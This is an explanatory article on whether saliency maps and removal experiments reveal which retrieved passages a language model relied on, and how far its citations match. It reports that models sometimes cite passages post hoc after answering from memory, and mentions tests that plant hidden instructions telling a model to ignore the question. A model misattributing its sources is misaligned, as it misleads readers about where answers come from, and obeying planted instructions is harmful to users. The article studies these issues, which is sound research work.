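# Saliency maps over retrieved text: whether they show which passage a language model relied on, and how far they agree with its citations

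## What it means for an answer to rely on a passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two stages. A search system first fetches documents that seem to match the question. The software then adds them to the language model's prompt, the text the model receives as input, and the model writes an answer. Each retrieved piece of text in the prompt is called a passage. Many of these systems also add citations, which are markers linking a statement in the answer to a passage, so that readers can see where the statement came from.

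A citation marker may not show that the answer came from the cited passage. A language model learns many facts in training and can often answer without any passages, so it may use this stored knowledge instead of the retrieved text or alongside it. A cited answer may therefore depend on the passage entirely, partly or not at all, and the wording can be the same in each case.

### From tokens to citations

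A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Germany is", the model will usually assign nearly all of the probability to "Berlin".

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write it as p(R | C, Q): the probability of a response R given a context C (here, the passages) and a query Q. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

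log p(R | C, Q) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The removal effect of a passage is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when someone deletes or hides that passage. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. A log-probability closer to zero means a likelier answer, and a fall of 0.69 means that the probability has halved. A passage can have an effect even if removing it doesn't change the answer. For example, the probability of "Berlin" might drop from 0.95 to 0.80, and the model would still answer "Berlin".

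*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Such a citation cannot record how the model reached its answer, because the search came afterwards. In other systems, the model is prompted or trained to write citations as part of the answer. This self-citation could reflect what the model used, though nothing guarantees it.

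A model generates a self-citation token by token, like the rest of its text. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, adds a citation. Their prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model mainly chooses between an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. van Dort and Heuss ran each question once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which copies most affected this choice. Much of the choice depended on whether the name in the question ("Uganda") also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word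 ("Kampala") was not among the strongest influences, although one would expect the citation to depend on it. The researchers conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. They tested only one fairly small model on short template sentences, and a model that cites by matching names could still point to the right passage most of the time, though not because the passage had produced the answer.

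A saliency map is meant to show which passages a model relied on without depending on the model's own citations. It gives each input token or passage a score for its influence on the output. Some maps use gradients, which measure how much the answer's probability would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent an input token. Others use attention weights, which govern how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. Both kinds require access to the model's internals. Adding up the token scores within a passage gives one score per passage, and the highest-scoring passages can then be compared with those the model cited. A map is still only a claim about what mattered, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) stresses, so it needs testing.

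### Four questions about one passage

"Did the model rely on this passage?" runs together at least four questions:

- Does the passage state or imply the claim? This is support, and one can settle it by reading the passage and the answer.
- Would the answer change if the passage were absent? This is dependence.
- Did information from the passage take part in producing the answer, whether or not the answer would have changed without it? This is internal use.
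- Does the model report the passage as its source, which in practice means citing it?

A small example from Wallat and colleagues shows how these differ. The question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the model answers "Berlin". One passage states that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Another mentions only that Berlin has the best night-life. The model may or may not already know the capital, where "know" means only that it can produce the answer with no passages in the prompt. In the table, the prompt contains only one passage at a time.

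| Passage and model | Support | Dependence | Internal use | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer. The model does not know it and takes it from the passage. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States the answer. The model knows it too, and both sources feed the answer. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| States the answer. The model answers from stored knowledge alone, then cites the passage. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
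| Only mentions Berlin. The model answers from stored knowledge, then cites the passage because the word is there. | No | No | No | Yes |
| Only mentions Berlin. The model does not know the capital, and the name tips its guess. | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These examples are hypothetical, and the one in which a passage tips the model's guess is not among Wallat and colleagues' own cases. They use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model first answers from stored knowledge and then cites a passage that seems to fit. The citation can be correct, as with the passage about the capital, or wrong, as with the passage about night-life.

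When a model can answer a question without the passage, neither its cited answer nor its answer after the passage is deleted shows whether it used the passage. Suppose two models can both answer "Berlin" without the passage, and only one uses it when it is provided. Both write "Berlin" and cite the passage, and both still write "Berlin" when it is deleted.

Changing the passage can do better. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a number such as a year with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value took it from the text, and a model that sticks to the original took it from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, they had 220 answers whose value the model could also produce with no passages. In 191 of the 220 it followed the edited passage anyway. So a model can know the answer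 and still read it off the page, and on this evidence that is the usual case. (Strictly, the edit shows what the model does with a false passage. That it had treated the true one in the same way is an inference, though a reasonable one.)

### A definition of a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited document is one of those that the system retrieved.
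2. The document supports the claim.
3. The document causally influenced the claim.

Most evaluations of citations check only whether the cited document supports the answer, which these researchers call correctness. Confusingly, some earlier work on RAG calls this same property "faithfulness". Under the definition above, support is necessary but not sufficient.

The definition refers to claims because models often attach a citation to only a fragment, such as the single word "tallest" in a sentence about the emperor penguin. The claim behind that fragment is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A passage can contain the word without supporting the claim, as the night-life passage contains "Berlin". An earlier version of the work, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), applied support and causal influence to the statement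 as printed, whereas the published definition applies both to the underlying claim.

"Causal influence" is ambiguous for the model that knows the capital and also uses the passage. Its citation is faithful if influence means internal use, but unfaithful if influence means dependence, because the model would give the same answer without the passage. Wallat and colleagues write of information flowing from the document to the claim, which favours internal use. They admit that this definition is abstract and offer two more concrete conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either say something different or reach the same statement by another route, such as another document or memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change. They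 tested only the second condition, by planting words from the answer in other passages, some random and some retrieved for the question but not cited for those words. The first is hard to test because a change of route inside the model does not show in the output, and they judged current methods too weak to detect it.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction between two ways that research communities have used the word "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, whether by containing the same words, paraphrasing it or logically implying it. Contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model when it produced the statement. The same sources would corroborate a statement whichever system wrote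 it, but a contributive attribution holds only for the model that wrote the answer.

Worledge and colleagues define a training source's contribution by how the model would behave if it had been trained without that source. In an appendix, they extend this to text in the prompt by considering what the model would have written without the source. They score the difference either by how far the probability of the original output shifts or by whether the output's meaning changes. For example, if a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers and removing a source changes this to "at least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed to the content of the answer. If the answer instead becomes "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute to its content, however much the probabilities shifted. For passages, the probability score is the removal effect, and the meaning score is a test of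 dependence. Both measure what changes when the source is missing, so a passage that the model used but did not need can score low on either.

A passage can corroborate an answer without contributing to it, as in post-rationalization. The reverse can happen when a model misreads its context, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose a passage reports that Bonn is no longer the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Bonn". Nothing in the prompt supports that answer, so a corroborative method finds no source for it. A contributive method should return the sentence about Bonn, which someone trying to fix the error would want to see.

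### Plausible and faithful explanations

People can judge whether a passage supports an answer, but their judgement can mislead when they evaluate explanations of models. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because someone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

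"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" uses an invented example to show that a heat-map over the input text can be useful without being accurate. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with nicer-looking maps and make better decisions, even though every map is false about what the model did. Using evidence that people marked in advance creates a milder form of the same problem, because it records what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use.

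This applies to saliency maps over retrieved text. If a model answered from stored knowledge, a map that highlights the sentence about Germany's capital would look right but be wrong. A map that highlights the night-life passage would look like a malfunction, but it would be accurate if that passage swayed the model's guess. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find counter-examples to any method, but they do not conclude that faithful explanation is hopeless. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

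### How a correct citation misleads

In van Dort and Heuss's example of a correct but unfaithful citation, a medical system answers a question about drug interactions from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. Abbas and colleagues hold that such a citation sends the reader to evidence with no confirmatory power. That seems too strong, because a reader who opens the document and finds the interaction described there has learned something about the drugs. The reader is wrong about where the answer came from, and therefore wrong to expect that a different document would have led to a different answer.

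That expectation sometimes fails. Abbas and colleagues ran their substitution on six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test kept the original value even though every passage now stated a different one. For the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims the models had drawn from the passages. How often a model kept the original value depended on the size of the edit. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 4.6% of claims when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In some cases, then, the model may have used the passage but kept the original date because the false one was absurd.

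Checking for support did not expose these answers. Abbas and colleagues used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and it separated claims from memory and claims from the passages no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it has written, so the claim always passes the check. That is surely right in ordinary use, when the passages are true. It fits their own test less well, because the edit had removed the agreement. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that still contained the value. The checker missed the contradiction, and three other checkers did no better. Better checkers might catch such contradictions, but they would still pass the drug-interaction answer, where the document and the model's memory agree.

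How much harm this does depends on what readers infer from a citation, and there is little evidence about that. Wallat and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations raised people's trust, but they acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations on trust still needs testing. Even so, they recommend that a model answering from stored knowledge omit the citation or name its own memory as the source.

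## Removal experiments: measuring reliance by taking passages away

Checking whether a saliency map is right requires evidence from outside the map, and most researchers get it by deleting passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reason that if a passage led the model to its answer, deleting the passage should substantially change how likely that answer is. A good map should therefore give its highest scores to the passages whose removal changes that likelihood most. Deletion tests whether the answer depends on a passage, but it doesn't show whether the model used the passage internally.

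### Leave-one-out

The simplest removal experiment is leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time. Researchers first give the model the full prompt followed by the answer it wrote, and record the answer's probability. They then delete the first passage from the prompt, keep the answer the same, and record its probability again. The drop in probability is the first passage's score. They restore that passage and repeat this for each of the others, so ten passages take eleven runs.

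Each run is a forward pass, in which the model processes a text once and returns a probability for every token in it. One pass scores the whole answer because the answer is already written. Generating a new answer is slower because each new token needs its own pass.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a variant that deletes one sentence at a time. They keep the original answer and, at each position in it, compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the deletion, not only the probability of the token the model wrote. They measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from zero, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to log 2. The divergence is therefore above zero if a deletion changes the model's second choice from "Bonn" to "Munich", even if the probability of its answer, "Berlin", stays at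 0.6.

On three question-answering datasets, this variant picked the sentence that the dataset's makers had marked as evidence more often than the comparison methods did, by about 10.7% on average. That sentence may not be the one the model used.

### How ContextCite works

Leave-one-out shows what happens when one passage is missing and nothing else. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many pieces at once and works out from the results how much each one matters:

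1. Split the context into pieces. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, but whole passages work in the same way.
2. Choose a random subset by keeping or deleting each piece with probability one half.
3. Run the model on the pieces that remain and record the probability p of the original answer.
4. Convert p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, whereas logits have no limits, which makes them easier to predict with a linear formula.
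5. Repeat with new random subsets, typically 32 in all.
6. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which pieces were present, and use its weights as the scores.

The formula is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the language model. For d pieces it has the form

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if piece i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is then the predicted change in the logit when piece i goes. To fit the weights, ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero.

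In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 subsets of those sentences, far fewer than the number of weights to fit. This can work because an answer usually depends on a few sentences. Here it depended on two, and the measured probabilities fell into four clusters, according to whether both sentences, only the first, only the second or neither was present. Removing both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result on sparse regression, which implies that the number of subsets needed grows linearly with the number of sentences that matter, but only logarithmically with the number of sentences in the context.

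ContextCite adapts LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers. LIME gives more weight to trials that resemble the original input, whereas ContextCite weights all its random subsets of the text equally. Its scores therefore mainly describe how the model behaves when about half the text is missing, although the model had all of the text when it produced the answer.

*Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to teach a search system which passages are useful. The method deletes random sets of whole passages and fits a similar linear surrogate. For that purpose, it scores the reference answer from the dataset instead of the answer the model wrote. If the model answered wrongly, a high score marks a passage that favoured the correct answer, and the passage behind the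 mistake may score low.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on answers whose cause was known. They hid instructions in the context, such as an order to ignore the question, and kept the cases in which the model followed them. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini had refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in protest, not to the planted text. ContextCite was probably right in this case, because the model refused to summarise the article even without the planted text.

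### Scoring a set of scores

Two measures are common for comparing attribution methods, whether the scores come from deletion, gradients or attention. The first is the top-k log-probability drop. Researchers delete the k passages with the highest scores and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

If deleting three passages lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the natural log of that probability falls by 1.39. A larger drop means the method that chose the passages found ones the answer depended on more.

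A drop means little without a control, because deleting any three passages may lower the probability. Suppose deleting three random passages lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 on average, a drop of about 0.29 in natural-log probability. Then only about 1.10 of the 1.39 drop reflects which passages the method chose. The random passages should also match the chosen ones in length, since otherwise a method that favours long passages would look better just because it removes more text.

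The second measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers delete random sets of passages and measure the answer's probability each time. For each trial, they add up the method's scores for the remaining passages and use the sum as its prediction. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predictions and measurements. It is 1 if they come in the same order, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. It uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size.

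### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both state the capital of a country, and the model answers correctly. The numbers below are invented.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.93 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Leave-one-out starts from the prompt with both passages. Deleting A lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so A scores 0.01. Deleting B instead lowers it to 0.93, so B scores 0.02. These low scores make both passages look irrelevant, although the answer would be unlikely with both removed. The model relies on having at least one of them, which leave-one-out cannot detect because it always leaves the other in place.

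Shapley values avoid the problem by considering every order in which the passages could arrive. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. If A arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.93. If it arrives after B, it raises it only from 0.94 to 0.95. The Shapley value is the average over the orders:

- A: ½ × [(0.93 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.94)] = 0.37
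- B: ½ × [(0.94 − 0.20) + (0.95 − 0.93)] = 0.38

Together they make 0.75, the whole difference between having both passages and having neither.

These values still do not show which passage the model used. It may have taken the answer from A and ignored B, but would have used B if A were missing. The table could look the same in that case, and B would still get 0.38. The values also do not show whether the passages are substitutes. Some questions need two passages together, as when one names a film's director and the other gives the director's birthplace. Suppose the probability is 0.95 with both, 0.25 with A only, 0.22 with B only and 0.20 with neither. The Shapley values are 0.39 and 0.36, almost the same as before, although the answer now fails if either passage is missing. Leave-one-out is more informative here, giving 0.73 and 0.70. To see how two passages combine, one has to look at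 the separate probabilities.

A measure that compares only rankings, such as LDS, can also miss this failure. In the first example, leave-one-out correctly ranks the four prompts as neither, A only, B only, both, so its LDS is a perfect 1. Yet its scores suggest that deleting both passages would cause a drop of 0.03, when the actual drop is 0.75.

The top-k drop reveals leave-one-out's mistake only when k is large enough. If we add a passage C that always contributes 0.03 to the probability, and keep the total with all three passages at 0.95, leave-one-out ranks C first, then B, then A. For k = 1, leave-one-out does better than Shapley values, because deleting C lowers the probability more than deleting either other passage. For k = 2, leave-one-out deletes C and B, and the probability falls only to 0.90, a drop of 0.05 in log-probability. Shapley values pick A and B, and the probability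 falls to 0.20, a drop of 1.56 in log-probability.

ContextCite lies between the two. Its random subsets sometimes omit both A and B, so it can detect the large fall. An ordinary linear fit to the logits of the four prompts, without the LASSO penalty, gives weights of 2.1 for A and 2.2 for B. These weights show that both passages matter, but the fit predicts a probability of 0.39 with neither passage, instead of 0.20. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail in this way when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest holding back a few subsets to check the surrogate's predictions before trusting its scores.

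The problem gets worse with more copies. If ten passages state the fact, a random subset omits all ten about once in 1,024 trials, so the answer will probably never fail in a run of 32 trials. Each copy then gets a weight near zero. Exact Shapley values would still add up to the right total, but each copy would get only a tenth of it, and a single passage with a modest effect could outrank them all. Retrieved passages often repeat one another because a search system chose them for the same question. The model's stored knowledge acts like another copy, but it can't be removed by deleting passages from the prompt.

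### Rescoring the answer or writing a new one

All these methods keep the original answer and measure how likely it would have been without a passage. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this approach local because it explains one particular text. Another approach is to delete the passage and have the model write new answers, which shows how the deletion affects the range of things the model might write.

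Rescoring takes little compute and can detect small changes, but it measures the probability of the original wording, which can fall even when removing the passage would change only the phrasing, as in Worledge and colleagues' example of the moon's diameter. Generating a new answer tests dependence directly, but someone must decide whether it means the same as the original. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the answer may also change when nothing has been removed, and the prompts with and without the passage each need several runs.

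The choice matters most when an answer builds on something the model wrote earlier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," where the passage supplied the birth year. To score the second sentence, ContextCite deletes the passage but leaves the first sentence in place. The model can still work out the age from the birth year, so the passage gets a low score even though the second sentence depends on it entirely.

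This is common in models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the reasoning may repeat every fact the answer needs. Suppose removing the passage but keeping the reasoning lowers the probability of "34" from 0.95 to 0.94, while making the model reason again without the passage lowers it to 0.05. The first drop measures only what the final answer draws directly from the passage, and the second also includes what reached the answer through the reasoning. Scoring the whole response at once would also detect the passage's influence, since "1990" would become unlikely without it, but would not show which claim the passage influenced.

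### Tracing influence through reasoning

Several recent methods keep the text fixed but trace influence through it. AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, divides the prompt and the model's output into units, such as sentences. It deletes each unit in turn, including the model's own reasoning steps, and measures the average log-probability per token of every later unit. A linear fit turns these measurements into a score for each pair of units. In the birth-year example, the passage would score highly for "He was born in 1990", and that sentence would score highly for the age.

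One forward pass measures how deleting a unit affects everything after it, so the number of passes grows only linearly with the number of units. Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on mathematics, science and logic problems with four open-weight reasoning models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than an earlier method that masks sentences, and up to 70–165% better than prompting a model for the scores. The test deleted units and measured the fall in probability, which favours a method based on deletion. It also used no retrieved documents.

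Pairwise scores still have to be combined to trace the answer back to a passage. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) start with any attribution method that scores everything before each generated token or sentence. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1 for each token or sentence. To find a passage's total influence, they multiply the scores along each path from the passage to the answer and add the products.

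For example, suppose "He was born in 1990" draws 0.9 of its influence from the passage and 0.1 from the question. "He is 34 years old" draws 0.7 from that first sentence, 0.1 directly from the passage and 0.2 from the question. The passage's total influence on the age is

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

instead of the 0.1 that a direct comparison would find. If A is the table of direct scores, the totals for all pairs are

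Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where the first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths with one step in between, and so on. Walker and Ewetz tested this on four Llama and Qwen models and reported average gains of up to 40% over the same attribution methods without the graph.

The scaling prevents the method from assigning any share to stored knowledge, because the influences on every sentence must add up to 1 and all of them lead back to the prompt. If a model answered from memory, its answer would still appear to come from some mixture of the passages and the question. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

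### Tracing influence through a conversation

A similar problem arises when an assistant searches, summarises what it found and answers several turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies an attribution method repeatedly to work backwards through such conversations. The method starts from a phrase in an answer, scores the earlier turns and selects up to three. If a selected turn is a user message, the trace stops there. If the assistant wrote it, the method scores the turns before it, repeating this for up to eight steps. If it is a tool result, such as the output of a database lookup, the trace goes back to the assistant turn that requested it.

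In one conversation, an airline assistant told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. A single pass gave the highest score to the previous turn, which confirmed the cancellation but did not mention insurance. Tokengeist instead traced the statement to an earlier turn in which the assistant had judged the customer eligible, and traced that turn to the health reason the customer had given and a database record showing the insurance.

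Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations and measured how often different scoring methods, including ContextCite, found the original sources. On the shorter conversations, ContextCite found 38–41% of the sources in a single pass, depending on the model, and 83–85% with repeated passes. On the longer ones, it found 22–28% in a single pass and 76–80% with repeated passes.

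Distance alone does not explain why single passes fail. With scores averaged from attention weights, a single pass on the shorter conversations found 65% of sources within four turns when the information came directly from the source, but only 30% when it had passed through one or two intermediate turns.

The benchmark shows that tracing in steps finds where information entered a conversation, but it does not establish that the models depended on those sources. Language models wrote the reference answers, with some human checking, and nobody confirmed the answers by removing turns. When Tang and colleagues scored turns only by how similar their meaning was to the phrase, without consulting the model, repeated passes still found 81% of the sources in the shorter conversations and 77% in the longer ones.

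### Side effects of deletion

Deleting text removes information, but it can also change the meaning or position of the text that remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text states that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York and that "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John instead. Whole passages depend on each other less than sentences do, but deleting one still shifts the position of those after it.

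Citation markers can make a removal experiment overstate reliance. If an answer contains the marker "[3]" and someone deletes passage 3, the marker becomes unlikely because it no longer points to anything. This lowers the answer's probability even if the model never used the passage, so it is safer to calculate the probability without the markers.

A prompt with text removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it processed the original. Some researchers therefore use less disruptive changes. When Tang and colleagues ran ContextCite, they blocked the model's attention to a piece of text instead of deleting it, which kept every other token in its place.

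Another approach hides only some of the tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that treats each token's score, between 0 and 1, as its chance of being kept. The test sets the numbers that represent the other tokens to zero and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift. Huang and Chan found that this makes comparisons between attribution methods unfair. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 60% of the tokens, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about 20%, so the first may do better simply because the model sees more of the text.

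Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For instance, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.70. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for different values of π and include random scores as a baseline.

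Soft changes probably do not remove the original problem. Tokens made of zeros are also unusual inputs for a model, and a half-hidden passage may still reveal a name. Huang and Chan offer one variation that bears on redundancy. They hold the attention weights at their values from the original run, so that the model cannot redirect its attention when tokens are removed. In the example of passages A and B, this would stop the model from shifting attention to B after A is removed. The result would better reflect how the model used A in the original run, but it would no longer test what the model would do without A.

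### Cost and closed models

The amount of compute a removal experiment needs depends mainly on how finely one divides the text. For ten passages, leave-one-out takes 11 forward passes and exact Shapley values take 1,024, one for each possible subset. For 100 sentences, leave-one-out takes 101 passes, and exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute, so researchers estimate them from samples. ContextCite usually takes 32 passes, which is more than leave-one-out needs for ten passages but far fewer than it needs for 100 sentences. Li and colleagues claim that their one-sentence-at-a-time method is up to three times faster than earlier ones. However, their formula for ContextCite's compute ignores the length of the context, so the number of passes is a safer guide. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose contexts average 94 sentences, their method needs about three times as many passes as ContextCite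 with 32.

Saliency maps are attractive partly because they avoid these repeated runs. Tang and colleagues timed both approaches on the same hardware with models of about seven billion parameters. Averaging attention weights took about 0.2 seconds per phrase on the shorter conversations, while ContextCite with 64 passes took 9.5 seconds. Tracing backwards through the conversation raised the times to about 0.6 and 23 seconds.

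Removal has an advantage over saliency maps when a model is available only through a commercial interface, because anyone who controls the prompt can delete a passage. However, rescoring an answer requires the probability the model assigns to it. Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method because it uses nothing from inside the model, but it still requires these output probabilities.

If the interface returns only text, researchers can generate many answers with and without a passage and count how often each answer appears. This method easily detects large effects but can barely detect small ones. Distinguishing a probability of 0.95 from 0.94, the effect of deleting passage A in the earlier example, would take roughly 4,000 answers from each prompt.

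The other option is to have an open-weight model read the closed model's text. Tang and colleagues did this for their longer conversations, using smaller open models to calculate scores for text that GPT-4.1 had produced. They defend the substitution by showing that tracing in steps also beats a single pass when a model analyses text it wrote itself. That supports the choice of method, but it does not show that the two models relied on the same turns. Deleting a passage from the open model's prompt shows what that model would do without it, but GPT-4.1 might have known the answer without the passage.

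## Gradient saliency: from token scores to cited documents

Software can use gradients to score every token of every passage from a single run, avoiding the repeated runs of a removal experiment. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes to the prompt, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as deleting a passage.

### What a gradient measures

A language model first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. In a model with seven billion parameters, the list typically has a few thousand numbers. The model then computes its output from the embeddings by arithmetic, so it is possible to calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number. The gradient is the full set of these sensitivities. If the gradient is 0.5 for one number, raising that number by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.005.

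Software finds the gradient with a backward pass, which starts from the output and works back through the model's calculations to the embeddings. One backward pass covers the whole prompt, however many passages it contains. The output has to be a single quantity, usually the probability of one answer token or the raw score that the model turns into that probability. (Researchers call this raw score a logit too, although it differs from the logit in ContextCite.)

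The gradient for "Berlin" describes how the model's output would change if the word's embedding shifted slightly. The shifted embedding usually matches no token in the embedding table, so no text prompt could produce it.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

Each token now has thousands of gradient values, and a saliency map needs one score. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, set out two common ways to get it. Write q(y | x) for the model's output for token y given the input embeddings x, and g(xᵢ) for the gradient of that output with respect to the embedding of token i:

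g(xᵢ) = ∇_{xᵢ} q(y | x)

gradient norm: S(xᵢ) = ‖g(xᵢ)‖₁

gradient times input: S(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ) · xᵢ

The L1 norm in the first score adds up the absolute values of the gradient. Other researchers prefer the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared gradient values. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient value by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products. If the output changed linearly as the embedding shrank to zero, this sum would equal the resulting drop in the output. The sum is therefore a rough estimate of the effect of removing the token, and its sign shows whether the token raised or lowered the output.

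These choices can change how the tokens rank. Suppose each embedding had two numbers, and the gradients were (0.3, −0.4) for token P and (0.6, 0) for token Q. The L1 norm ranks P first, at 0.7 against 0.6. The L2 norm ranks Q first, at 0.6 against 0.5. If Q's embedding is (−1, 3), gradient times input gives Q a score of −0.6, so the token that the L2 norm ranks first now counts against the answer.

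Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show gradient methods disagreeing about a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. For one review, the L2 norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and a third gradient method put it in the middle. They also trained models to rely on planted words and checked whether each method found those words. Some of the most popular settings did badly even on simple cases. The settings that affected the results included the norm and whether the gradient was computed from the probability or the raw score. Their classifiers were much smaller than the models that answer from retrieved text, but the same choices arise in both.

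### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-number example:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because the function is flat there, although setting x to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called saturation.

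Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, which stands for missing information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In practice, software averages the gradient over a set of points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points, so the method loses much of the speed of computing a single gradient. For text, i indexes the numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its own embedding.

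The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Methods with this property, called completeness, can still divide the difference in different ways. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole change to x₁, the smaller number, while the Shapley value method splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer their own method, integrated gradients, on other grounds, but concede that the choice between these two results seems somewhat subjective.

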